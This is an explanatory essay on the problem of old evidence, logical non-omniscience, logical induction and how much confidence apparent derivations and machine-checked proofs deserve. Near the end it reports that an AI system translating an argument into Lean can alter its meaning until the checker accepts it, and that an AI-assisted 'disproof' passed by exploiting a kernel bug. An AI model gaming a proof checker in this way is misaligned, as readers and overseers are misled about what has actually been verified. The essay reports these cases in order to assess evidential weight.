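new P(H) = P(H | A) × new P(A) + P(H | not-A) × new P(not-A).

If H has a probability of 0.8 given A and 0.2 given not-A, then raising the probability of A from 0.1 to 0.7 raises the probability of H from 0.26 to 0.62. A doesn't have to become certain, so this reasoning can apply to Einstein's explanation even though it was incomplete.

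However, their argument depends almost entirely on their assumption. They say it is equivalent to saying that A confirms H, so the complaint they endorse against Earman, that he begged the question, applies to them as well. They also concede that it is an empirical question whether scientists have an explicit probability for A and revise it as theories are proposed and abandoned. A scientist who has never looked for rivals could easily believe A, so its value as evidence must depend on how hard people have searched for them.

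### Does the entailment support the theory, or does the orbit?

Howson objects that the whole approach misidentifies what confirms a theory, and he considers this objection devastating. Physicists agree almost unanimously that Mercury's orbit confirmed general relativity, and Einstein himself called it an important confirmation. Garber instead says that a fact of logic confirmed the theory, namely that it entails the orbit. Logicians can code sentences as numbers, which turns "H entails E" into a statement of arithmetic. Howson finds it bizarre that a theory of gravity should gain support from arithmetic.

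The objection only partly applies to Garber, because he was addressing just the dynamic problem of why confidence rose in 1915. For the static problem, he assumed that one could ask how confident people would have been if they hadn't known E. So he need not contradict the physicists.

Jeffrey nevertheless saw that Garber's condition, which compares P(X | H) with P(X | not-H), leaves out both E's truth and anyone's belief in E. He therefore took the discovery to be that H entails the true answer to some question, such as how the tides behave. He proved that this discovery supports H more strongly than discovering only that H entails some answer, unless the agent was already sure that H entails no false answer. In his version, the entailment and the known fact together support the theory.

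Sprenger gives E a larger part. He imagines a scientist who understands the theories well but reasons imperfectly and does not know the whole record of observations. For this scientist E is not certain, so it makes sense to ask how strongly H predicts it. Sprenger imposes three conditions on the scientist's probabilities:

- If H is true and entails E, then E is certain.
- If H is false, learning whether H entails E does not change the probability of E. Suppose we know that Steven has cancelled his ski trip, and he mentions that he would have bought a new winter jacket for it. We should not become more or less confident that he will buy one.
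- If H is true but does not entail E, the probability of E is below a threshold, which is the odds of X given H divided by the odds of X given not-H. If X and H are independent, the threshold is 1.

He proves that learning X then raises the probability of H above the level that E alone gives it. Suppose H starts at 0.2, and X has a probability of 0.5 whether or not H is true. Let E have a probability of 0.1 if H is false and 0.2 if H is true but does not entail E. Before the scientist knows whether X is true, the probability of E given H is the average of 1 and 0.2, which is 0.6, and taking E into account raises H to 0.6. Once the scientist learns X, the probability of E given H is 1, and H rises to about 0.71. In this calculation E already supports H before the derivation, and the derivation shows that the support is stronger than it seemed. This fits what physicists say about Mercury better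 than Garber's own model does.

Eva and Hartmann object that it is unclear whose probabilities these are. Well-informed experts often disagree, as cosmologists do about how probable the data make dark matter. This is a serious difficulty, similar to the one van Fraassen raised about imaginary histories of science.

They also object to the threshold. Someone sitting at a desk may be very confident that it is sunny outside while knowing that sitting there has nothing to do with the weather, so E can be highly probable even when H does not account for it. This objection is weaker, because Sprenger's other conditions imply that the threshold is exactly the point above which learning X lowers confidence in H instead of raising it.

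### Explanations that fall short of proof

Kinney (2017), in *Inductive explanation and Garber–Style solutions to the problem of old evidence*, accepts Garber's treatment of entailment for the sake of argument but argues against extending it to explanations that only make E probable. Suppose doctors know that a patient has lung cancer and then discover that smoking explains lung cancer, meaning that it makes lung cancer sufficiently probable. Should they become more confident that the patient smokes?

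Kinney thinks the answer depends on what people know about frequencies. If they already knew how often smokers get the disease, that knowledge had already fixed their confidence, and the explanation adds nothing. If they have only just learned the frequencies, they have new evidence, so the problem of old evidence doesn't arise.

In the remaining case, there are no frequencies. For example, two materials are stored together in a warehouse for the first and only time, and the warehouse burns down. Later, a new chemical hypothesis implies that a fire was likely. Kinney argues that because there have been no other events like this fire, nothing justifies assuming that the hypothesis is more likely to explain it if the hypothesis is true. Hartmann and Fitelson's conditions therefore lack a justification in such cases, and they lead to a false conclusion when frequencies do exist.

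Fitelson suggested in correspondence that one could reply by reading "explains E" as "is accurate about E". For example, scientists might have data that a certain line fits best, and later find that a theory they developed independently implies that line. Kinney answers that this is a case of entailment, which Garber's proposal already covers.

Kinney argues against Sprenger that false theories can explain as well as true ones. Hotelling's model in economics assumes that people move in one dimension and that goods differ only in their distance from the buyer, yet it makes the clustering of electronics shops around London's Tottenham Court Road less surprising. If truth and explanatory power are independent, Sprenger's threshold requires E to be more probable when H is true and explains it than when H is true but doesn't explain it. Kinney thinks that known frequencies make this condition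 false too.

A weakness of the argument about frequencies is its assumption that doctors who have the data have also seen what follows from it. A hospital's doctors might have thousands of patient records and never have compared the smokers with the non-smokers. When they make the comparison, they learn something that was implicit in the records. Kinney's claim that there is no moment of surprise in such cases is true only of someone who has already done the calculation.

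His more general point, which he takes from William Roche and Elliott Sober, is harder to answer. Once we know that H entails E, learning that H also explains E gives us no further reason to believe H. If this is right, logical learning is best understood as learning about entailments and probabilities, regardless of what we call an explanation.

### No general condition

Eells doubts that any single set of assumptions will cover every case in which discovering X should raise confidence in H. The answer depends on what H and E are about and on what else the agent believes, which is why the same kind of discovery raises confidence in general relativity but lowers it in the theory of acupuncture. He compares this with ordinary evidence, where nobody expects a general proof that evidence supports hypotheses, because each case depends on particular facts. He recommends studying actual episodes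 in the history of science instead. The conditions proposed so far support his view, since those that guarantee a rise tend either to exclude genuine cases, as Jeffrey's does, or to come close to restating the result.

Garber's comparison of P(X | H) with P(X | not-H) still applies whenever the agent conditionalizes on X, but someone has to estimate the two probabilities. Glymour, who heard the proposal before his own book appeared, agreed that discovering a logical connection is what matters, but he regarded the change in confidence as at best a by-product. Garber replied that connections are too easy to find. With a contrived auxiliary hypothesis, the results of a sociological survey can count as an instance of an equation in physics. Probabilities are needed to identify the connections that deserve attention.

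### Which logical truths may a reasoner miss?

An agent that uses Garber's calculator must be certain of every tautology in its small language, meaning every sentence that is true because of how words like "and", "or" and "not" combine its units. This requirement is too strong in one way, since, as Eells objects, some of these tautologies are enormously complicated. It is also too weak, because the agent may still doubt "everything that is F is F", which the calculator treats as one unit.

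It can also set different requirements for sentences of the same form. An agent may have to be certain that "if A, then B" is true because the form of A and B guarantees it. The same agent may be unsure whether H entails E, even though H and E have the same internal structure as A and B. Howson calls this selective blindness. The agent's bets are coherent only if we ignore what the sentences mean.

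Garber anticipated part of this. A scientist who knows about Mercury's orbit is certain that if general relativity is true, the perihelion advances, because astronomers have observed the advance. The scientist can still doubt that general relativity logically entails it. Garber was also willing to require certainty about any entailment that is a tautology in the agent's language, since the derivations that interest scientists are rarely so simple. But the agent would then be certain of every tautology, however long, and still be free to doubt trivial truths of other kinds.

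Eells thinks the boundary should depend on how complex a logical fact is, so a rational agent would have to recognize simple facts but could be unsure of complicated ones. Rationality might then come in degrees, depending on where an agent's boundary falls. This would require a measure of logical complexity, which Eells did not try to define.

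## How can a reasoner have probabilities for what it has not worked out?

Garber's calculator lets a scientist doubt that one sentence entails another, but only after someone enters the claim of entailment. Most reasoners have far more left to work out than the claims entered this way. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) uses the 87,653rd digit of pi as an example. Someone who has not computed it would sensibly give each digit from 0 to 9 a probability of about 0.1. The probability axioms forbid this, because the digit follows from arithmetic.

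### Impossible worlds

In 1962 the logician Jaakko Hintikka published what became the standard model of belief. An agent in this model believes whatever is true in every scenario, or *world*, that it has not ruled out. Logical truths hold in every possible world, so the agent believes all of them. To avoid this result, Hintikka in 1975 defended adding *impossible worlds*, which are scenarios that contain a contradiction the agent has not yet noticed.

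For the digit of pi, this means ten worlds, one for each digit, with a probability of 0.1 each. Nine of them are impossible, but the agent doesn't know which. Suppose a program then computes the digit and gets 7. The agent lowers the probability of the other nine worlds to 0 and raises the probability of the world with 7 from 0.1 to 1. If a calculation had shown only that the digit was odd, five worlds would have remained, with a probability of 0.2 each. Deduction rules out worlds just as the witness's report ruled out faces of the hidden die.

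Hintikka admits contradictory worlds only if they look possible to the agent, which rules out a world where it is both raining and not raining. To define which worlds look possible, he uses a construction by Veikko Rantala that treats a world as an urn full of individuals. To check whether every country borders another, you draw a country and then look in the urn for a second one that borders it. Ordinary logic assumes that the urn has the same contents at every draw. In Rantala's urns the contents can change between draws, so a contradictory description may seem to fit. Hintikka admits such an urn if nobody could detect the change within a set number of draws. An agent with a limit of three must notice any contradiction that shows up among three individuals, but can miss one that takes four.

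This comes close to the measure of logical complexity that Eells wanted, but it covers only one kind of complexity. A tautology built from "and", "or" and "not" needs no draws, so the agent has to recognize it however long it is.

### Too many impossible worlds

Halpern and Pucella (2007), in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, prove what happens without any such restriction. In their impossible worlds, any set of sentences can be true. An agent can then give 80% to rain and 80% to no rain:

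| World | Probability |
|---|---|
| Only "it is raining" is true | 0.2 |
| Only "it is not raining" is true | 0.2 |
| Both are true | 0.6 |

The probabilities of the worlds must still add up to 1, but the only rule left for the agent's confidence in sentences is that each figure must lie between 0 and 1. This is so permissive that the theory fits any reasoner, and we can't use it to criticize anyone's reasoning.

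*Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience* makes a similar objection to a proposal by the philosopher Robert Williams, who replaces the logically possible worlds with whatever might be true as far as the agent is concerned. Suppose someone gives rain a 50% chance, snow a 50% chance, and "rain or snow" a 75% chance. If they think it can't both rain and snow, the last figure should be 100%. But nothing limits what might be true as far as they are concerned, so a defender of the proposal can always say they must think it might do both, which would make 75% fine.

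Williams suggested a limit in reply to a draft. Someone might accept classical logic in a way that restricts them to classical possibilities, whatever they say. This brings back the original problem because, as he conceded, such a person would have to be as confident of Fermat's last theorem, which took mathematicians over 350 years to prove, as of the axioms of arithmetic.

Unrestricted impossible worlds also disrupt how probability theory handles propositions. In that theory, a proposition is a set of worlds, and if a set has a probability, so does its *complement*, the set of all other worlds. Normally, the complement of the worlds where "it is raining" is true is the set of worlds where "it is not raining" is true. But if any set of sentences can be true together, every sentence is true in some world where "it is raining" is also true, so no sentence is true in exactly the worlds of the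 complement. The same goes for every other sentence, and combining propositions with "and" and "or" produces more sets that no sentence describes. Under the theory, the agent therefore has at least as many inexpressible attitudes as expressible ones.

One repair is to require "not" and "and" to behave normally in every world. The agent must then follow every inference that uses only those two words, however long. Another repair is to deny that the extra sets represent beliefs. The probabilities of the worlds then become a roundabout way of listing the agent's confidence in each sentence, as in the table about rain.

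These objections are serious for a theory that admits every contradiction, but they barely affect the ten worlds for the digit of pi. "Not" and "or" behave normally in all ten, and only the arithmetic goes wrong. The worlds where the digit isn't 7 are exactly those where "the digit is not 7" is true. The drawback, which Garber accepted, is that this assumes the agent never makes a mistake with "and", "or" and "not".

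### Other models of limited knowledge

Halpern and Pucella compare impossible worlds with three other ways to describe an agent that misses some consequences of what it knows.

| Approach | When the agent knows a sentence |
|---|---|
| Syntactic | The sentence is on a list of what the agent knows |
| Awareness | The sentence is true in every world the agent considers possible, and the agent is aware of it |
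| Algorithmic knowledge | The agent's algorithm returns "Yes" when given the sentence |
| Impossible worlds | The sentence is true in every world the agent considers possible, including impossible ones |

Under the algorithmic approach, for example, a program that has computed only the first 50,000 digits of pi could return "?" for a claim about the 87,653rd digit.

If we model only knowledge, all four approaches can describe an agent that knows any given list of sentences and nothing else. The proof for the awareness approach uses an agent that considers no world possible. Every sentence is then trivially true in all of the agent's worlds, so the agent knows exactly the sentences it is aware of. This construction fails once we add probabilities, because they require at least one possible world.

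Once Halpern and Pucella add probabilities, the four approaches differ in what they can describe. The syntactic and algorithmic definitions of knowledge don't depend on the worlds the agent considers possible, so probabilities over those worlds make no difference to them. The awareness approach keeps all the standard axioms, so equivalent sentences must have equal probabilities even if the agent has never noticed that they are equivalent. It can describe a model that doesn't know how many of Brazil's neighbours have a Pacific coast, but only the impossible-worlds approach can describe one that is 90% sure of the geographical facts and only 60% sure of the count that follows from them.

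### Answering only for known logic

Ian Hacking had proposed a different solution in his 1967 paper "Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability". He kept the axioms but limited when they apply. An agent has to be certain of a logical truth only when it knows that it is one, and has to add the probabilities of two claims only when it knows that they exclude each other. An agent that changes its confidence after a deduction is therefore meeting a requirement that did not apply until it learned the result, so the change does not imply that its earlier confidence was an error.

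This requires an answer to the Dutch Book argument, whose force depends on which cases count as possible. A bet is not irrational merely because it loses in the actual world. The civil rights leader Stokely Carmichael later took the name Kwame Ture. Someone who had never heard this could sensibly make bets that lose in every world where the two are the same man. Hacking treats ignorance of logic the same way. He counts only the *personally possible* worlds, which are those the agent has not yet ruled out by observing, remembering or reasoning.

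The same change works for the argument from accuracy. In either case, an agent's confidences are acceptable if and only if it could get them by taking a weighted average over its personally possible worlds. The weights add up to 1, and a claim counts as 1 in worlds where it is true and 0 in worlds where it is false. The bets on Brazil at 90% and 60% pass this test before the derivation but fail it afterwards, because the derivation rules out any world where the facts hold and the count is wrong.

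Suppose an agent has some confidence in each of three sentences, A, B and C. C is the sentence "A or B", but the agent has not looked at how C is put together.

| What the agent has noticed | Worlds left | What its confidences must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | Each lies between 0 and 1 |
| C says "A or B" | 4 | C is at least as probable as A and as B, and no more probable than their sum |
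| Also that A and B exclude each other | 3 | C is exactly as probable as A and B added together |

The standard axioms come back one at a time, as the agent learns the logical facts that they depend on.

If ruling out a world and changing one's confidence are separate events, this theory does forbid something, although the first row may suggest that it too forbids nothing. A logic teacher has proved many times that "if p then q" implies "if not q then not p", and has thereby ruled out every world where this principle fails. If a lapse leaves the teacher only 50% confident of it one afternoon, the teacher has broken the theory's rule. On Williams's version, a critic could take the 50% as a sign that, for this teacher, the principle might be false.

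The reply is good but incomplete, because applying the rule requires a way to tell, independently of an agent's confidence, what the agent has ruled out. A language model's reasoning trace is a partial record of this. It shows which steps the model wrote down, but not whether the model's answer depended on them.

Another worry is that an agent might rule out worlds without noticing what the remaining ones have in common. Someone could eliminate nine digits one by one and fail to see that only 7 is left. A defender of the theory can answer that this person has not yet ruled out the world where the digit is none of the ten. This answer is consistent, but it means that even very obvious contradictions must sometimes count as personally possible.

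*Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience* amends Hacking's proposal in two ways. First, the axioms apply to what an agent is in a position to know, because otherwise an agent could escape them by refusing to draw conclusions. Second, following Gilbert Harman, they apply only to claims that the agent is considering or ought to consider. This explains the case of Kelly and the grizzly cub differently from how Smithies does. Kelly ought to care whether she is in danger, and the conclusion is one step away. Most logical truths would only clutter her mind, so she does nothing wrong by ignoring them.

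### Is it rational to avoid reasoning?

Hacking saw that a theorem of I. J. Good's shows why an agent that has to answer only for what it has worked out can still have reason to work out more. Suppose someone offers $10 for naming the 87,653rd digit of pi in one guess. An agent that gives each digit a probability of 0.1 can expect to win $1 on average by guessing. If it computes the digit first, it can expect the full $10, so the computation is worth up to $9. The agent can therefore be criticized for guessing if the computation would cost a cent, but not if it would cost $20.

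Good proved that information that takes no resources to acquire never lowers the utility an agent expects from its later choices, as long as the agent conditionalizes on what it learns. A similar result holds for accuracy. For an agent that can reason without using resources, the result amounts to a demand for logical omniscience, but not for omniscience about the world, because observations still take resources. This recovers Smithies's contrast between logical and empirical ignorance without making every limited reasoner irrational.

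It also needs no fixed boundary between simple and complicated logical truths. A logician may have no excuse for doubting a law that a first-year student can reasonably doubt, because the student would have to work much harder to derive it. However, the theorem assumes that the agent interprets the results of its reasoning correctly. An agent that often makes mistakes but is certain of every conclusion can do worse by thinking longer.

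### A market in mathematical claims

Nothing so far explains why the agent should start with 0.1 for each digit. If all ten worlds are personally possible, Hacking's rules also permit 0.9 for the digit 7 and 0.1 shared among the others. In their work on *logical induction*, Garrabrant and colleagues fill part of this gap by studying how an agent's confidence develops over time.

"Logical Induction" treats the agent as a market. Each mathematical sentence is a stock worth a dollar if true and nothing otherwise. Every day, the agent publishes a price for each sentence, which is the probability it assigns to that sentence, and must buy or sell at that price. Meanwhile, a theorem prover keeps adding to a list of proved sentences. The agent's task is to set good prices long before the prover reaches the sentences.

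The agent's opponents are *traders*, computer programs that respond to each day's prices with orders to buy and sell. On day n, a trader can compute for no longer than some fixed power of n, such as n³ steps. This limit addresses a complaint that Garrabrant and colleagues take from Eells, that a bookmaker can run an ordinary Dutch Book against an agent by knowing just one logical fact that the agent doesn't.

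A trader's performance on a given day is measured by what its holdings would be worth in each scenario that the prover's list has not yet contradicted. These scenarios play the same role as personally possible worlds, and each new proof removes some of them. A trader *exploits* the market if the possible value of its holdings grows without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. The agent is a *logical inductor* if no trader exploits the market. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for any such theorem prover, some computer program meets this standard.

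Several results follow from the standard:

- The price of each sentence eventually settles down. If it kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever.
- The prices that the agent settles on obey the probability axioms. For example, if one sentence entails another, the second ends up at least as probable.
- The price of a sentence never settles at a dollar unless the sentence is provable, or at zero unless its negation is.
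- The agent learns statistical patterns. If it has no quick way to predict distant digits of pi, it comes to give "the nth digit is 7" a probability of about 10% for large n.

The argument for the last result is roughly this. About one in ten of the digits of pi computed so far is a 7. If the agent kept pricing the claim that a new digit is a 7 at 20 cents, a trader could sell it one share for each new digit. The trader would collect 20 cents per share and pay out a dollar about one time in ten, for an average profit of 10 cents per digit. That profit would keep growing forever, so a logical inductor cannot keep making the mistake. Here the agent learns the probability of 0.1 from the digits it has already seen, whereas in the example of the ten worlds it was only assumed.

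This is the strongest general result on the subject, but it provides little help with a real system. The theorem establishes that some program can stay ahead of every trader that works within the time limit, but not that a computer could run the program fast enough to be useful. The standard also concerns only the long run. A trader can earn only a limited amount in a limited number of days, so the agent would still be a logical inductor if its first million days of prices were replaced with random numbers. A language model that answers a question about Brazil after one page of reasoning is like an agent in those early days, when the standard does not constrain its prices.

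For the same reason, the standard can't be used to judge a single change in confidence. When Garrabrant and colleagues heard that Yitang Zhang had proved a bound on the gap between prime numbers, they were tempted to become more confident of the twin prime conjecture, which holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. They ask how much more confident the proof should have made them, but their criterion doesn't give a figure. They acknowledge that the way their algorithm updates its probabilities is not very transparent, and that a more principled account of individual updates may be possible.

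### At the moment of derivation

The theories give different instructions to a model that is 90% sure of the geographical facts, F, and 60% sure of the count, C, and has just derived C from F. On the standard theory, it should correct a mistake. If it uses impossible worlds, it should delete the world where F is true and C is false, then scale up the rest. But its two confidences do not determine how much probability that world had. These are the two extremes:

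| | Least weight on the deleted world | Most weight on the deleted world |
|---|---|---|
| F and C both true | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| F true, C false (deleted) | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| F false, C true | 0 | 0.1 |
| F and C both false | 0.1 | 0 |
| **New confidence in F** | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| **New confidence in C** | 0.86 | 1 |

The model becomes more confident of the count in both cases, and slightly less confident of the facts. If it had already assigned a probability to each world, it would conditionalize. If it had not, the extended version of Hacking's theory requires *superconditioning*, meaning the model must act as though it had held one set of such probabilities all along and then conditionalized. Under any other plan, a bookmaker could combine bets from before and after the derivation so that the model is guaranteed to lose.

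Deleting a world changes nothing in the Mercury case, because Einstein was already certain of the advance and so gave no probability to the world where general relativity is true and the advance does not occur. That case needs Garber's method of conditionalizing on sentences about entailment, so a full account of logical learning has to include both methods.

The rule in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience* concerns the act of reasoning. When an agent is considering F and C and can know that F is true only if C is, it must raise its confidence in C or lower its confidence in F until C is at least as probable as F. It must also make the change because of that knowledge, so an agent that got its confidences from Howson's drug would break the rule even if the figures were exactly right. The rule doesn't determine which of the two confidences should change.

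Logical induction requires an agent to adjust its probabilities to a new proof eventually, but sets no deadline. Suppose the theorem prover has established that F entails C, but the agent still prices C at 60 cents and F at 90. A trader can buy C and sell F, keeping at least 30 cents each time. If the gap never closed, the trader's profit would grow without limit, so the agent has to close it eventually.

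Deleting the worlds that a derivation rules out is safe only if the derivation is correct. Suppose a bug makes the program print 3 when the digit of pi is 7. The agent then gives zero probability to the only world that was possible, and conditionalizing can never raise a probability from zero. A rule that applies only to what the agent can know does not require this change, since nobody can know that the digit is 3 when it is 7. But the agent cannot tell this case from one in which the program is right. It would do better to conditionalize on the fact that the program printed 3, which leaves some probability for the other nine digits. Even when the derivations are correct, someone who chooses which proofs an agent sees may be able to steer its confidence.

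## Which beliefs should move after a derivation, and how far?

A reasoner who derives C from A learns that A cannot be true while C is false. If its confidence was 0.9 in A and 0.6 in C, it has to raise its confidence in C or lower its confidence in A. Harman (1984), in *Logic and Reasoning*, argues that the rules of logic don't settle the choice, because logic concerns which claims imply which others, while reasoning is a way of changing one's beliefs. "p" and "if p, then q" together always imply q, but a person who believes both should give up one of them if q is absurd. A shopkeeper who adds up the day's receipts and finds that the shop sold 4,000 umbrellas should suspect that a receipt is wrong.

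Harman adds that people who find a contradiction in their beliefs may lack the time or ability to work out how best to fix it, so they should sometimes leave it in place and try to keep it isolated.

### Raising the conclusion or lowering the premise

Deleting the impossible case and scaling up the probabilities of the rest usually changes the reasoner's confidence in both A and C, by amounts that depend on how the two were related beforehand. If the reasoner treated them as independent, meaning that learning one would not have changed its confidence in the other, then the probability of each combination is the product of the probabilities of its two parts.

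| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A and C both true | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 | 0.54 / 0.64 = 0.84 |
| A true, C false | 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 | 0 |
| A false, C true | 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 | 0.06 / 0.64 = 0.09 |
| A and C both false | 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 | 0.04 / 0.64 = 0.06 |

Confidence in A falls from 0.9 to 0.84, and confidence in C rises from 0.6 to 0.94. In terms of odds, the rule for the premise is

odds of A after = odds of A before × P(C | A).

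Here the odds go from 9 to 9 × 0.6 = 5.4. Confidence in A falls further the less the reasoner expected C to be true if A was. Suppose the shopkeeper is 90% sure that the receipts are right but gives sales of 4,000 umbrellas a probability of 0.001, again treating the two as independent. After the shopkeeper adds up the receipts and gets 4,000, confidence in the receipts drops below 1%, while confidence in the total rises only to about 1%.

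Deletion lowers the probability of A whenever the deleted case had any probability, which seems wrong for some derivations. A model that counts Brazil's Pacific neighbours should not become less sure that Peru has a coast. The same problem arises when someone learns an "if-then" sentence from another person, and several philosophers have concluded that Bayesian norms do not determine a single correct response. Eva, Hartmann and Rafiee Rad (2019) argue in *Learning From Conditionals* that a core of widely accepted norms does determine one.

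For derivations, much depends on where the original figures came from. If the model's 0.6 was a quick guess that made no use of the facts about coasts, it was never evidence against those facts. The model can then keep A at 0.9 and recalculate C. C is certain if A is true and, by the old estimate, has a probability of 0.6 if A is false, so the new figure is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.96. The shopkeeper is in the opposite position, because the estimate of umbrella sales rests on years of experience. Applied to the original numbers, the options are:

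| Response | New confidence in A | New confidence in C |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the impossible case and scale up the rest | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Keep the confidence in A and recalculate C | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Keep the confidence in C and recalculate A | 0.54 | 0.60 |

All of these make C at least as probable as A, which is all that the derivation itself requires.

### Several premises

Most derivations have more than one premise, so the conclusion can be less probable than any of them. Harman's example is the inference from A and B to "A and B". If neither premise is certain and neither guarantees the other, the conclusion is less probable than either.

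The philosopher Hartry Field proposed a rule that allows for this, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic* presents. If n premises entail C, then

P(C) ≥ P(A₁) + … + P(Aₙ) − (n − 1).

In terms of uncertainty, which is 1 minus confidence, the rule is that the conclusion's uncertainty must not exceed the total uncertainty of the premises. Suppose the model in the Brazil case relies on nine facts, one for each neighbour, and holds each at 0.98. The uncertainties add up to 0.18, so its confidence in the count must be at least 0.82. With fifty premises at 0.98, the uncertainties add up to 1, and the rule sets no minimum above zero. A long, valid argument from well-supported premises may therefore give little reason to believe its conclusion.

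An author can reasonably be confident of each claim in a book and still write in the preface that the book must contain some mistake. If the book makes 300 independent claims and each is 99% probable, the chance that all of them are true is about 5%.

Like the requirement for a single premise, Field's rule lets the reasoner either raise the conclusion or lower the premises.

### How much an apparent derivation is worth

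The calculations so far assume that the derivation is correct, but a reasoner usually knows only that it has produced something that looks like a derivation. The reasoner can treat this as evidence about C by asking how likely it was to produce that apparent derivation if C is true and how likely if C is false.

Let p be the reasoner's confidence in C before it starts. Let t, the success rate, be the probability that it produces an apparent derivation of C if C is true. Let f, the *false-derivation rate*, be the probability that it produces one if C is false. Bayes' theorem then gives

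new confidence = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

With p = 0.5 and t = 0.8, the result depends on f as follows:

| False-derivation rate f | Confidence after an apparent derivation |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.89 |
| 0.4 | 0.67 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 |

In the last row, nothing changes, because the reasoner would have come up with an argument for C just as often if C had been false.

How far confidence should move depends on where it started and on the ratio of t to f. A cautious reasoner with t = 0.08 and f = 0.01 seldom finds a derivation, but when it does, its confidence should rise from 0.5 to 0.89, the same as for a reasoner with t = 0.8 and f = 0.1. Becoming better at constructing arguments may not help if it raises both rates together. With the same ratio, confidence in a claim that began at 0.05 should rise only to 0.30.

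This is Garber's comparison of P(X | H) with P(X | not-H), except that X is now something the reasoner can observe. The reasoner is seldom in doubt that it has written what looks like a proof, even though "H entails E" may still be false. The same reasoning applies to the program that might print the wrong digit of pi. If the program is right 99% of the time and otherwise prints each wrong digit equally often, a reasoner that gave every digit a probability of 0.1 should now give the printed digit 0.99 and split the remaining 0.01 equally among the other nine.

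The weak point is estimating t and f, which vary with the method and the kind of question. A list of nine countries that anyone can compare with a map has a lower f than a page of loose argument about which side will win a war. A reasoner that uses its average error rate for both will trust the argument too much and the list too little.

### When a computer checks the proof

The *invariant subspace problem* illustrates how much f can vary. Every linear transformation of a finite-dimensional complex space maps at least one line into itself. For decades mathematicians asked whether, similarly, every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space maps some closed subspace, other than the zero subspace and the whole space, into itself.

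In January 2013 Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced a proof that the answer to the invariant subspace problem is yes. A gap came to light within days and they withdrew the paper, according to Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026). In 2023 Per Enflo, who had helped settle the question for a more general class of spaces, and Charles Neville each posted another argument for yes. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic published a counterexample found by its model Claude, which proves that the answer is no.

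Specialists had thus produced at least three apparent derivations of a false claim. These cases show that f is well above zero for informal proofs of famous problems, even when experts write them. We can't calculate f from them, because nobody knows how many other mathematicians tried to prove the same thing and announced nothing.

Anthropic published its counterexample with a proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics whose checker accepts a theorem only if each step of its proof follows from earlier ones. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes a separate rebuild of that proof and reports that the rebuild passed three checkers written in different programming languages. The auditors also removed the word "closed" from the theorem, which makes the theorem false, and confirmed that the proof then failed.

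For a proof like this, f is close to zero. If f is 0.001 and t is 0.8, even someone who gave the counterexample a 1% chance beforehand should now be 89% confident of it, and someone who started at 50% should be at 99.9%.

The rest of f comes mostly from bugs in the checker and mistakes in stating the theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example of such a mistake. Fermat's last theorem concerns positive whole numbers, but an obvious way to write it in Lean also allows zero, which makes the statement false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This error is harmless because nobody could prove the false statement, but other mistakes make a theorem easier to prove.

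A checked proof may also prove something other than the theorem the reader cares about. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and 290 of the results came with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of those does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not said that it did, but a reader who knew only that a paper came with checked code might have applied a tiny f to a theorem that no computer had checked.

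Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that OpenAI's formal proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, does not match the written proof it was meant to verify. An AI system that translates an argument into Lean can change the argument's meaning until the checker accepts the translation. The formal proof should therefore raise readers' confidence in the formal theorem more than their confidence that the written argument is sound.

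### Deriving the same thing twice

If one derivation justifies raising confidence from 0.5 to 0.89, two justify raising it to 0.985, provided their mistakes are independent. Each derivation then multiplies the odds by t / f, which is 8 in the example, so two take the odds from 1 to 64.

But if the Brazil model wrongly believes that Ecuador borders Brazil, its second count will repeat the mistake in the first.

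Suppose f is still 0.1, with 0.08 coming from fixed misconceptions, which produce the same false derivation every time, and 0.02 from random slips, which a second attempt would rarely repeat. Suppose also that a reasoner who can derive a true claim once can do so every time. Repetition then filters out the slips but leaves the misconceptions, so f never falls below 0.08 and the odds can't rise above 0.8 / 0.08 = 10.

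| Successful derivations | Confidence if mistakes are independent | Confidence if most mistakes are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.889 | 0.889 |
| 2 | 0.985 | 0.909 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.909 |

The reasoner with misconceptions gains almost nothing from further derivations after the second, even if it does a thousand more. A different method, such as looking at a map, would help it more.

The same problem affects computer checkers. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers, and Lean's official checker accepted it. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the proof exploited a missing check in the program. The third-party checker lean4lean had the same bug because its author had copied that part of the official checker's design. Agreement between the two was therefore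 only slightly stronger evidence than either verdict alone.

Another checker, nanoda, did not have the same bug. A week-old version of it accepted the false proof only because of a second, unrelated bug, which its developers had already fixed. Since the proof needed two different bugs to pass both programs, nanoda's acceptance was stronger evidence than lean4lean's, though still not conclusive.

Lean's developers have since tried to make the remaining mistakes independent. One new checker comes with a proof that its rules are consistent, but a bug in the Lean compiler could still affect it (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). The developers translated the checker into Rust and proved that the translation follows the same procedure. The Lean and Rust compilers are very unlikely to have the same bug.

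Adding more checkers doesn't help with a mistake in the statement of the theorem. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) presents a deliberately faulty version in Lean that accepts 3 and 3 as the two primes for every even number from 6 upwards, including 20. All six checkers correctly accepted the proof, because the faulty version is a theorem, although it is a different statement from Goldbach's conjecture.

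### What to expect before reasoning

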